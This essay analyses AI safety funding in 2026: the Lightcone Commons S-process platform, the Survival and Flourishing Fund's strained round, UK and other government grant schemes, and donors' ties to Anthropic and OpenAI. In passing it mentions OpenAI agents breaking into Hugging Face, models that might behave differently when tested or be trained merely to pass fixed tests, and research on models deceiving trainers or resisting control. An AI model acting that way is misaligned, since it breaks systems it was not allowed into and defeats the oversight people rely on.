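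This check may work for evaluators with well-known opinions. If a well-known writer has praised an organisation for years and then ranks it near the bottom, people will notice. A new donor with no record could hide a conflict of interest much more easily, and new donors are the people the platform most wants to attract. The check also depends on funders looking closely at other people's rankings, which takes up some of the time the platform is supposed to save them.

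The S-process has been tested less as a way to coordinate funders than its history suggests. Funders have distributed more than $100 million using software developed by Habryka's team and its partners, but usually very few funders took part at a time. A round in late 2023 had two, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2024 and 2025, twelve evaluators advised Tallinn alone. Those rounds tested whether one donor could use many advisers, not whether many donors would share costs honestly.

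### Lightcone Commons' terms and first round

Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join Lightcone Commons as a funder. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 percent, with lower rates for very large donors. These fees come on top of the grants, so a $20 million round would cost up to $1 million to run. Habryka plans a round every three months and hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

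The design suits rich people with little time. Habryka estimates that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. He estimates about 10 hours for a donor who has to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects personally. Mowshowitz expects many new donors to be busy people with expertise in other fields, including Anthropic and OpenAI employees who can sell shares when their companies go public. He thinks that without something like Lightcone Commons, these donors will tend to choose safe and familiar organisations, rely on cautious intermediaries that all make similar mistakes, or leave the money unspent.

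The fee could also ease the shortage of people who can judge grants. Seven evaluators had confirmed for the first round, including Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If funders sent $20 million through the seven equally, each evaluator would earn about $57,000 for a first round that Habryka says takes at least 60 to 80 hours. People who would never leave their jobs to become grantmakers might accept those terms, though they would lack Coefficient Giving's private information about grantees.

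In July Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders adds up to about $24.3 million:

- $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders put in another $10 million
- about $5 million from Moskovitz
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
- about $300,000 from two other individuals

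These amounts give an effective number of funders of 4.0, somewhat above the 3.0 for the whole field in 2026. The round still depended heavily on Moskovitz. The listed sums from funders other than Moskovitz and Tallinn come to about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn's condition required. If Moskovitz had withdrawn and nobody had made up the shortfall, the round could have lost Tallinn's money too.

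Recommendations were due around 23 October 2026. On 1 November, Manifund's list of funders still showed the organisers' forecast for the round, which had grown to $45 million, rather than the total of grants made. The larger forecast suggests donors were interested, but it can't show which projects the evaluators agreed on or whether the funders accepted the split the software proposed.

### The strained round of 2026

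The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round is better evidence of how the method works when there is more money to distribute than planned. The fund had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds that year, according to an announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory. The main round alone distributed about $63 million. A large donor can evidently join an S-process without first building a staff the way Moskovitz did.

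The number of applications grew too, from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. Mowshowitz spent more than that in every round he joined, sometimes several times more, and in 2026 he still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

*SFF is very suboptimal* describes one task in which evaluators had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, which allowed 18 to 24 seconds per application. Evaluators also had to enter opinions on at least 50 of them, which allowed at most 36 minutes for each if they spent all 30 hours on this. The writer read no application in full and noted that evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

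Some evaluators also had trouble expressing their views as numbers, so the software can divide a bill according to values that nobody holds. One evaluator first entered values implying that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million, then changed some of them when the writer objected. A participant, who may have been that evaluator, replied that the original choice made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the critique.

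The head of the company that runs the fund disputed some of the details. He wrote that evaluators did divide up the applications, and that the required work had grown only because they had to skim about 80 more. He also pointed out that the fund had approved more than $8 million in "speculation grants" in April and May. People with their own budgets make these grants quickly, to help projects that can't wait five months for the main decisions. Despite these complaints, the critic guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. So the round doesn't refute Alexander's argument that part-time evaluators can do useful work, but it suggests they were near their limit at about $60 million.

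Lightcone Commons tries to reduce the load by letting evaluators specialise. Its staff give each application preliminary ratings and subject tags, and evaluators can ignore anything outside their field, as Mowshowitz plans to do. The application form has only four required sections, which should save applicants time but may also attract more of them.

Specialisation can bring back a version of the waiting problem, because each evaluator may leave an unusual project to somebody else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has generally assigned every application to at least one evaluator for investigation, whereas Lightcone Commons doesn't require anyone to look closely at any particular application. Its 2 percent fee gives evaluators no special reason to look for neglected projects, because the fee depends on how much money funders delegate to an evaluator and is the same whether that person finds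 a new organisation or recommends a well-known one.

### Creating projects and steering them

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating exceptional projects, rather than from choosing among projects that are barely good enough. If so, the S-process is most efficient at the less valuable part of the job. It can rank existing organisations, but where the field has a gap, there is no application to rank.

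In the comments on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a reader objected that evaluators hired for three months can't do active grantmaking, because they can't promise a founder money on behalf of the fund. Another commenter, who had tried active grantmaking in reproductive genetics, said that each grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months. It is hard to spend that time when no funder has said how much it would pay for a good result.

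In reply, Habryka proposes that funders give selected people, whom he calls direct grantors, budgets that they can spend immediately and on their own. A direct grantor might give a new project $10,000. If the next round allocates $40,000 to the same project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $30,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower, although funders can choose to refund grants to projects that narrowly missed funding. A grantor who keeps anticipating the evaluators' choices can therefore keep making grants with the same money.

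Manifund's regranting programme, which followed the FTX Future Fund's model, already works in a similar way. It began with a plan to allocate about $2 million over six months. Its regrantors can find an important group early, as they did with Timaeus. Habryka's repayment rule is a useful addition for a grantor who recognises good work before the evaluators do, but it works against one whose taste differs from theirs. That grantor runs out of money unless a funder notices that the grants turned out well and tops up the budget.

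Direct grants can help someone explore an idea, but they are usually too small to launch a large organisation. The commenter in reproductive genetics made this complaint about similar budgets elsewhere, because biology projects tend to need hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands. The main rounds are also limited in size. Four rounds a year of $15 million to $25 million each would distribute $60 million to $100 million, or 6 to 10 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. Resolution's $160 million would use up all the money in at least six such rounds.

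*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* lists other things a permanent foundation can do more easily: offer money on condition that an organisation changes its plans, make a promise that lasts several years, keep a sensitive grant private, and assign someone to follow each grantee. An evaluator who may be gone next year can express wishes, but grantees don't know how much weight to give them. Habryka thinks his platform could preserve knowledge about grantees much better than Coefficient Giving does, but admits this is unproven. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's staff add that three to six of its evaluators usually return each year and that 30 to 40 people with speculation budgets form a lasting group.

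These weaknesses matter less if a foundation and a platform both exist. Coefficient Giving could create a company scorecard and pay for its first two years, and funders on Lightcone Commons could then split the cost of keeping it independent. But the platform splits costs only among the funders who use it, and although Moskovitz takes part as a donor, Coefficient Giving's much larger budget remains outside the platform. When evaluators recommend an organisation that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, they can't learn this from the software, and the main effect of their recommendation may be to save Good Ventures some money.

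### Harmful grants and the power of administrators

Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto over another funder's grant. Habryka wants people with very different views to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of whatever they agree on. Without a veto, the unilateralist's curse remains. Requiring every funder to approve the final result doesn't help, because each approves only its own list.

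The platform makes it easier for funders to hear warnings. Evaluators can comment on each other's work, and funders can read the arguments or watch recorded debates before they commit. Habryka thinks this also protects donors from being misled. He argues that foundation staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to the donor, whereas evaluators with different outlooks will point out each other's mistakes. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* is sceptical, arguing that evaluators who compete for a funder's trust have even more reason to tell the funder what it wants to hear. Both effects are plausible, and the 2 percent fee strengthens the incentive to please funders.

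Cost splitting mildly deters funders from backing a project alone. In the earlier example, B pays $75,000 for the project if A also wants it and $150,000 if A refuses. The higher cost might make B reconsider an expensive project, but it would hardly discourage a rich funder from backing a risky $50,000 publicity campaign.

Somebody also has to run the procedure, and that person has some power over the results. Habryka selects the evaluators, except those the funders bring, and serves as one himself. His staff rate applications before the evaluators see them. If funders keep changing their lists in response to each other, he can arrange a compromise or remove one of the funders, though he thinks this is very unlikely. He may also refuse to process a grant through his own organisations, though the funder can still send the money directly.

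He complained to Chen that managers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had suddenly blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations in 2026, which affected about 25 groups and delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The figures are his guesses, but *SFF is very suboptimal* also mentions confusing new rules meant to limit the share of advocacy projects. So the administrators of a decentralised method made a decision that affected a whole category of applicants.

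Habryka plans to publish the platform's code within a few months of the first round, so that unhappy users could run their own copy. Publishing it would also help if Lightcone Infrastructure ran out of money, a risk that one of Mowshowitz's readers raised after seeing its repeated fundraising appeals. But attracting funders and evaluators to a copy would be harder than copying the software, because each benefits from using the same platform as the others.

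### Prizes and purchase commitments

Funders can also spend money with fewer grantmakers by paying for results instead of choosing who should try. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to send a reusable crewed spacecraft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams competed and together spent more than $100 million before one of them won in 2004. Advance purchase commitments work similarly for products. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if the vaccines met set standards. In both cases experts had to define the goal, but nobody had to judge the competitors in advance. The competitors still needed money to start, and a small AI safety nonprofit might have to get that from a grantmaker.

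Some AI safety work fits this pattern. A funder could pay anyone who reproduces a published experiment, proves a stated theorem, or builds an auditing tool that detects flaws deliberately planted in a model. Rules for a prize for making an advanced AI system safe would be much harder to write. The sponsor would want evidence that the system behaves well when it detects no sign of testing, and in situations nobody has anticipated. Any fixed test could reward a team for training a model merely to pass it. Researchers running a vaccine trial can count how many people fall ill, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model more capable than today's would resist human control. For such research, somebody still has to judge whether an approach is promising before the result is known.

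## Whether government money adds separate judgement

Public bodies in the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and the EU now work on AI safety, and several give grants, so governments also pay people to judge safety research. A government that chose its grants well, and differently from Coefficient Giving, would give the field a second opinion funded by taxpayers. But some of these bodies mainly do their own testing of AI models, so their budgets are a poor guide to how much funding outside researchers can get.

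### Budgets and grants

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years, but warned that actual spending might differ. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

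In October 2026 the British finance ministry promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period this money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

UK AISI has run three grant schemes. The first supports 20 projects on protecting systems such as healthcare and transport from AI failures. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* gives a limit of £200,000 per project, so the scheme costs at most £4 million. The second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 for research on misuse and security. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as a £5 million programme. The third and largest, the Alignment Project, has £27 million, partly from companies and philanthropies.

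The UK's other main funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious research in many fields. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for mathematical methods that could guarantee how an AI system will behave. An early call for theory offered up to £3.5 million in its first year, for 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. Nine more teams joined in 2025 to work on uses in safety-critical settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Recipients listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include researchers at the universities of Manchester and Kent.

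The American equivalent of UK AISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, when its name changed to include "Super Intelligence". It tests models and is not a significant source of grants. The US National Science Foundation does give grants, and in 2023 it started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

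Other governments have promised modest sums. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. In 2025 Australia announced A$29.9 million over four years, and the EU's AI Office set aside about €9 million for help with safety evaluations. Not all of this budgeted money will become research grants.

### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

A 2026 data study of the field's history concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It counts as safety funding the budgets of state testing institutes and a US military programme on defending AI models against deceptive inputs. Its largest government item is the £100 million that the UK promised in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI. At $125 million, that promise alone exceeded what the study records for the two main philanthropic funders that year, about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $42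 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

However, the taskforce's money had to cover its own staff and computing as well as outside research, probably for more than one year. The study also seems to count all of the Alignment Project's funding as government money, including OpenAI's contribution.

Even with these choices, the study itemises less government money overall (about $339 million) than philanthropic grants (about $415 million). The philanthropic total also leaves out most of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, for which the study had no total. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million that year, more than all the government money in the study. So governments overtook philanthropy in 2023 only if one counts a state laboratory's multi-year budget as a single year's funding for the field.

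### The effective number of funders with governments included

Government money can make funding less concentrated even if it doesn't exceed philanthropic funding. The table below gives a narrow count, which includes only money for outside researchers, and a broad count, which adds the institutes' own testing and research.

| Public body | Basis for the estimate | Narrow, 2026 | Broad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
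| UK AISI | Alignment Project awards; £60M budget for 2026/27 | $29M | $80M |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59M, assumed to last four years | $20M | $20M |
| EU AI Office | €9M, all counted in one year | $10M | $10M |
| Canada's institute | One-fifth of C$50M | $7M | $7M |
| Australia's institute | One-quarter of A$29.9M | $5M | $5M |
| US National Science Foundation | $15M of its own money, assumed to last three years | $5M | $5M |
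| US centre | $10M a year | $0 | $10M |
| **Total** | | **$76M** | **$137M** |

The narrow column is generous because it treats all the Canadian, Australian and EU money as grants and removes only OpenAI's contribution from the Alignment Project. Adding these sums to the philanthropic table gives the following results. For 2025, the UK AISI entry uses its two smaller grant schemes in the narrow count and its £66 million budget in the broad one. The other entries stay the same.

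| Funders counted | Coefficient Giving's share, 2025 | Effective number, 2025 | Coefficient Giving's share, 2026 | Effective number, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | 72% | 1.9 | 54% | 3.0 |
| With government grants (narrow) | 65% | 2.2 | 52% | 3.3 |
| With all government safety work (broad) | 58% | 2.8 | 50% | 3.5 |

Governments did more to balance Coefficient Giving in 2025 than they do in 2026. Philanthropic giving tripled between the two years, while the UK institute's planned budget fell slightly. Counting a third of the extra £120 million in 2026 would raise the broad figure for that year from 3.5 to 3.6.

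A still broader definition would include the £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence that make up the rest of the British security package. There is some reason to include them, since the OpenAI Foundation's entry in the philanthropic table also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. If the whole package were counted in one year, the effective number would reach 4.2 and Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 39 percent. But a researcher studying whether AI models deceive their trainers can't apply for funding to a centre that looks for weaknesses in power grids.

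### Who chose the Alignment Project's grants

The Alignment Project is the best test of whether a government funder judges for itself, because it funds the same kind of research as the philanthropies. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had raised this to £27 million by the first awards in February 2026.

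The partners are a mixture:

- public bodies, including ARIA, the national research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Canadian and Australian institutes
- the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, the last of which provides computing power
- philanthropies and investors, including Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Halcyon Futures

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Public money made up at most the remaining £21.4 million and probably less, but UK AISI's announcement doesn't give a breakdown. Coefficient Giving is not on the list of partners.

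UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 percent of the total. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant was to spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor", and a panel that excluded the assigned sponsors would then assess it. Each partner could also score applications by its own criteria before the final decision.

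That last rule could have given companies and philanthropies a say over public grants. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it did not influence the selection, and that its money funded more of the projects reviewers had already approved. If so, UK AISI directed OpenAI's money much as Coefficient Giving hopes to direct new donors' money. The other partners may have behaved differently.

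The choice of topics suggests separate judgement. Applicants had to address either how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions it attempts, or how to design one that doesn't attempt them. The institute invited researchers who had never thought about AI safety. In one project, economists from Yale and MIT study how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what designers should let it remember or forget. Another, at Stanford, tests a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the research agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad.

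Open Philanthropy had mainly funded ways to measure AI systems. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, it gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Transformer gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy.) The Alignment Project's £27 million, about $36 million, was three times as much. A government institute had briefly become a serious alternative to the dominant funder for technical alignment and oversight work.

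It is harder to tell whether the money reached new people. UK AISI's announcement doesn't record how many of the 60 recipients already had philanthropic grants. It describes three in detail, two of which are the university teams above. The third is LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build an AI system with as few goals of its own as possible. LawZero already belongs to the AI safety field, but three projects chosen for publicity aren't a reliable basis for estimating the proportion of newcomers.

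On the first application form, UK AISI asked for researchers' past publications, a plan and a budget, but didn't ask about other grants. It may have asked shortlisted applicants later. Its Challenge Fund at least requires research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Officials can't enforce this well unless they know what private funders are planning.

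### People who move between government and philanthropy

Geoffrey Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project started, and the institute's alignment team had offered to advise the project's grantees. Irving and some of that team have since left for Resolution, which has $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

The project's future became less certain at about the same time. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still expected it that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said instead that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The loss of key staff, a shortage of money or a decision to wait for results could explain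 the change.

Irving's move may show that Coefficient Giving came to share his judgement. It doesn't show that he had been following Coefficient Giving's judgement while in government. The institute brought the researchers together and gave them time to develop an agenda, which a philanthropic funder then paid them to expand. That is a useful role for a public body, but the field now has fewer independent decision-makers than if the same people were still choosing grants inside the government.

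The Alignment Project's outside advisers also overlap with the philanthropic network. UK AISI lists seven people who guide its research focus. They include Bengio, whose nonprofit received a grant, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. These ties don't show impropriety, and nothing suggests that the advisers voted on individual grants. Five of the seven, including Bengio, are university professors, in subjects from cryptography to psychology, so the project drew on a wider group of experts than Irving's career alone would suggest.

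ARIA also changed the leadership of its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who started the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it from the beginning, became director. The agency therefore kept what they had learned about grantees, which Coefficient Giving says is an advantage of having permanent staff.

### What governments can do better, and what can stop them

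Governments have to answer to people that private funders don't. When the US centre stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, members of Congress asked why. Coefficient Giving's grantees and critics can complain that it publishes few detailed explanations, but only its donors can require it to publish more.

Universities know how to apply for government grants, and public funders are used to handling many applications, so government funding could bring in many researchers who have never heard of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tax revenue doesn't depend closely on the price of AI shares, so a crash that ruined several technology donors at once would leave most of UK AISI's budget intact, though it might hurt partners like OpenAI.

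Governments have a different weakness. A change in politics can redirect a whole institution. In April 2026 the US centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear politicians will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

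Congress might give it some protection. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill is still at an early stage, and even if it passed, Congress would decide each year how much money to provide. The outlook for grants is also poor. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that overall federal science funding is set to fall in 2027. The pledged $5 billion is for using AI in research, not for making AI safe.

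A public funder can also change direction without political pressure. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI. It paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, then cancelled the grant. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains that AI was advancing faster than expected, so ARIA moved the money into mathematical tools. ARIA also thought countries had become less likely to agree soon on a shared way of checking AI systems, so it turned towards making society more resilient. The programme now emphasises cybersecurity. These are sensible reasons, and Coefficient Giving might have done the same, but applicants can't rely on a public funder to be steadier than a private one.

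Government grants can also be slow. Applications to the Alignment Project closed on 10 September 2025 and decisions were due in November according to the guidance, but the public announcement came on 20 February 2026. Some applicants may have heard earlier. Resolution's grant was several times larger than the whole Alignment Project and took six weeks.

UK AISI normally pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress. A university can cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but a new nonprofit with no savings may not be able to. The institute makes exceptions case by case, but its payment rules otherwise favour established organisations, whatever the reviewers think of a newcomer's ideas.

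Some work falls outside government schemes. A campaign to halt AI development, or a report arguing that the government's AI policy is reckless, would not answer either of the Alignment Project's two research questions. Even if officials approved every good technical proposal, groups doing this other work would still depend entirely on private donors.

Public institutes may also hesitate to criticise AI companies. UK AISI relies on agreements with developers for access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic help fund its grants. The two companies have also promised the UK's planned AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. UK AISI still publishes unwelcome findings about their models, but taxpayers' money doesn't make an institute independent of companies whose cooperation it needs to do its job.

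### How the five premises fare

Government money does most to weaken the premise that people able to judge AI safety work are scarce and judge best as one team. Without needing Coefficient Giving's records, UK AISI used its own staff and outside reviewers to assess more than 800 proposals, many of them for kinds of research that Open Philanthropy had funded little. Nobody yet knows how good the choices were, because the projects have only recently begun. The departure of Irving and his colleagues also shows that public and private funders compete for some of the same experts, so such experts are still scarce.

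ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme weakens the claim that only a dominant funder can organise projects that fit together. ARIA chose a goal, divided the work into mathematical theory, machine learning and practical uses, and invited teams to work on each part. This is close to active grantmaking, and the plan didn't come from Coefficient Giving. But the programme covers only one approach to AI safety, and ARIA dropped the machine learning part before it was finished.

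Government money mostly doesn't affect the case for having one decision-maker to prevent double funding and gaps. The Alignment Project's partners can avoid funding the same proposal twice because they choose from a shared set of applications. But Coefficient Giving isn't one of those partners, and a government can create new gaps by starting a scheme one year and dropping it the next. For example, a private funder might turn down a theoretical project because it expects a second public round to pay for it, and that round might then be cancelled.

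Governments make little difference to the risk that a harmful project will find a backer. They are unlikely to fund a publicity campaign that Coefficient Giving rejects as reckless, because their schemes don't cover such work. They could fund technical research that a private funder rejects as dangerous, which would make that funder's refusal less likely to stop it. The Alignment Project is probably less likely to do this than a single enthusiastic donor would be, because it uses panels and has several partners, although those checks may also stop some unusual but valuable projects.

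Government money barely reduces the advantage of a large budget and quick decisions. ARIA can make fairly large grants, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for cyber defence. The Alignment Project normally gave at most £1 million per grant. A group with plans on the scale of Resolution's would have needed more than a hundred grants of that size.

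## Whether the new funders decide independently

Government schemes don't fund groups that campaign against AI development, so these groups depend on private donors. Having more donors to ask helps little if every donor refuses for the same reason. Funders correct one another's mistakes only when their decisions differ. Donors may decide alike because they own shares in the same companies, take advice from the same people, or learned to think about AI in the same circle.

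### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic. So Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic all have an early Anthropic investor behind them. Anthropic didn't disclose the size of each stake, and any of these investors may have sold or given away shares since. But even a small stake can now pay for many grants. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* One-thousandth of that is $380 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding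 in all of 2025.

Some of these donors had ties to AI before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company Meta now develops AI models, and Schmidt made his at Google. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI. Together with Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, these donors' organisations account for $1,434 million of the $1,852 million Manifund expected for 2026, or 77 percent.

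Suppose a crash in AI shares made those five funders halve their giving while the others gave the same amount. The field would lose 39 percent of its money, yet the effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 4.0 because the largest funder would give less. The measure does not account for the risk that one event could hurt most funders at once. Halving is probably too large a cut for Coefficient Giving, since Meta still earns most of its money from advertising, but about right or too small for a foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in one AI company.

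Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood is funded by Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If it does, a finding bad enough to lower a company's share price would also reduce the money available for the next investigation. The problem is still mostly in the future, because Redwood has a two-year commitment and the money behind it comes from a fortune that began with Facebook.

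### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, has the closest tie to an AI company. Its 26 percent stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). An October 2025 agreement with regulators also left the foundation's board in control of the company, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company.

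Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience, and OpenAI's former vice president of global impact runs its work with civil society. The foundation has also hired Schmidt Sciences' former head of safety and Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, though Trefethen works on life sciences. Before 2026 the foundation had little experience of giving money away. Observer reports that it gave $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

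Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the resilience programme covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. For model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and advances in alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation adds industry standards to this list. So the foundation may well pay people to find fault with OpenAI's products.

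Zaremba doesn't mention slowing or stopping AI development, or campaigning for laws that would restrict it. He compares AI with electricity, which frightened people so much in its early years that some cities debated abandoning it. Instead, he writes, society built insulated wires, circuit breakers and safety codes. The comparison assumes that development will go ahead and that society should adapt to it. Someone who thinks AI may escape control before anyone develops adequate safeguards would object to that assumption and have no obvious part of the programme to apply to, though Zaremba says the four areas are only a start.

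The foundation also has a financial reason for caution. A campaign or law that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion on paper, five times what Manifund expects the whole resilience programme to give in 2026. The foundation could answer that it doesn't need to fund a campaign because it controls the company and its board could order changes directly, but applicants still can't count on that board to fund pressure on itself.

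Also, only part of the programme's money is available to AI safety groups. If the four parts received equal amounts, model safety would get about $62 million of the estimated $250 million. Counting only that sum would raise Coefficient Giving's share of 2026 funding from 54 to 60 percent and lower the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.6. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a separate $50 million that has gone to 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations. Those recipients may choose any AI tool or none, but the fund has little to do with AI safety.

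The foundation decides separately from Coefficient Giving, so it could fund a research group that Coefficient Giving had misjudged. But it would be a much less reliable source of money for a group that both OpenAI and Coefficient Giving thought was wrong about AI development as a whole.

### Whether donors spare the companies that made them rich

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and many employees have made smaller pledges. Transformer quotes a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who expects such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". These donors could fund research that makes Anthropic look responsible and pass over groups that want it to stop.

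Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this already happens. She has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Close personal ties between the two organisations make this easy to suspect. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders.

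The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that owning shares in an AI company decides what people fund. In that round Tallinn and Moskovitz, who had both invested in Anthropic, funded PauseAI Global, which also wants a halt and campaigns against Anthropic's core business. But Moskovitz's money reached PauseAI Global once people outside Coefficient Giving were choosing the grants, so who evaluates the applications may matter more than where the money came from.

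Funders could also be biased without thinking about money. In a discussion of why advocacy groups get so little, one commenter pointed out that Moskovitz can hardly be acting from greed, since he is giving away most of his fortune. The commenter suspected instead that people want the businesses they believe in to succeed, and that funders hire staff who sincerely share their outlook. Employees of AI companies are selected even more strongly for their beliefs. Somebody convinced that building advanced AI is reckless probably won't take a job building it, so employees who give according to their beliefs will mostly not give to PauseAI. An applicant who wants AI stopped will therefore fare about as badly with sincere donors as with self-interested ones.

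Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, hopes that Anthropic's staff will spend money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. He would worry more if they gave to causes they had never worked on. But he also told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry to account.

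### Rules against conflicts of interest

Karnofsky raised a practical form of this problem. He led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The policy recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky then noted that many Anthropic employees move in the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

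A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares can still care about the share price. If a third of its budget comes from people who hold those shares, a harsh report could reduce its donations, either because the donors take offence or because the share price falls and they have less to give.

Nonprofits deal with this very differently. The rules below are those that Transformer found in March 2026.

| Organisation | Its work | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
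|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests advanced models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports journalists and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and currently from their employees |
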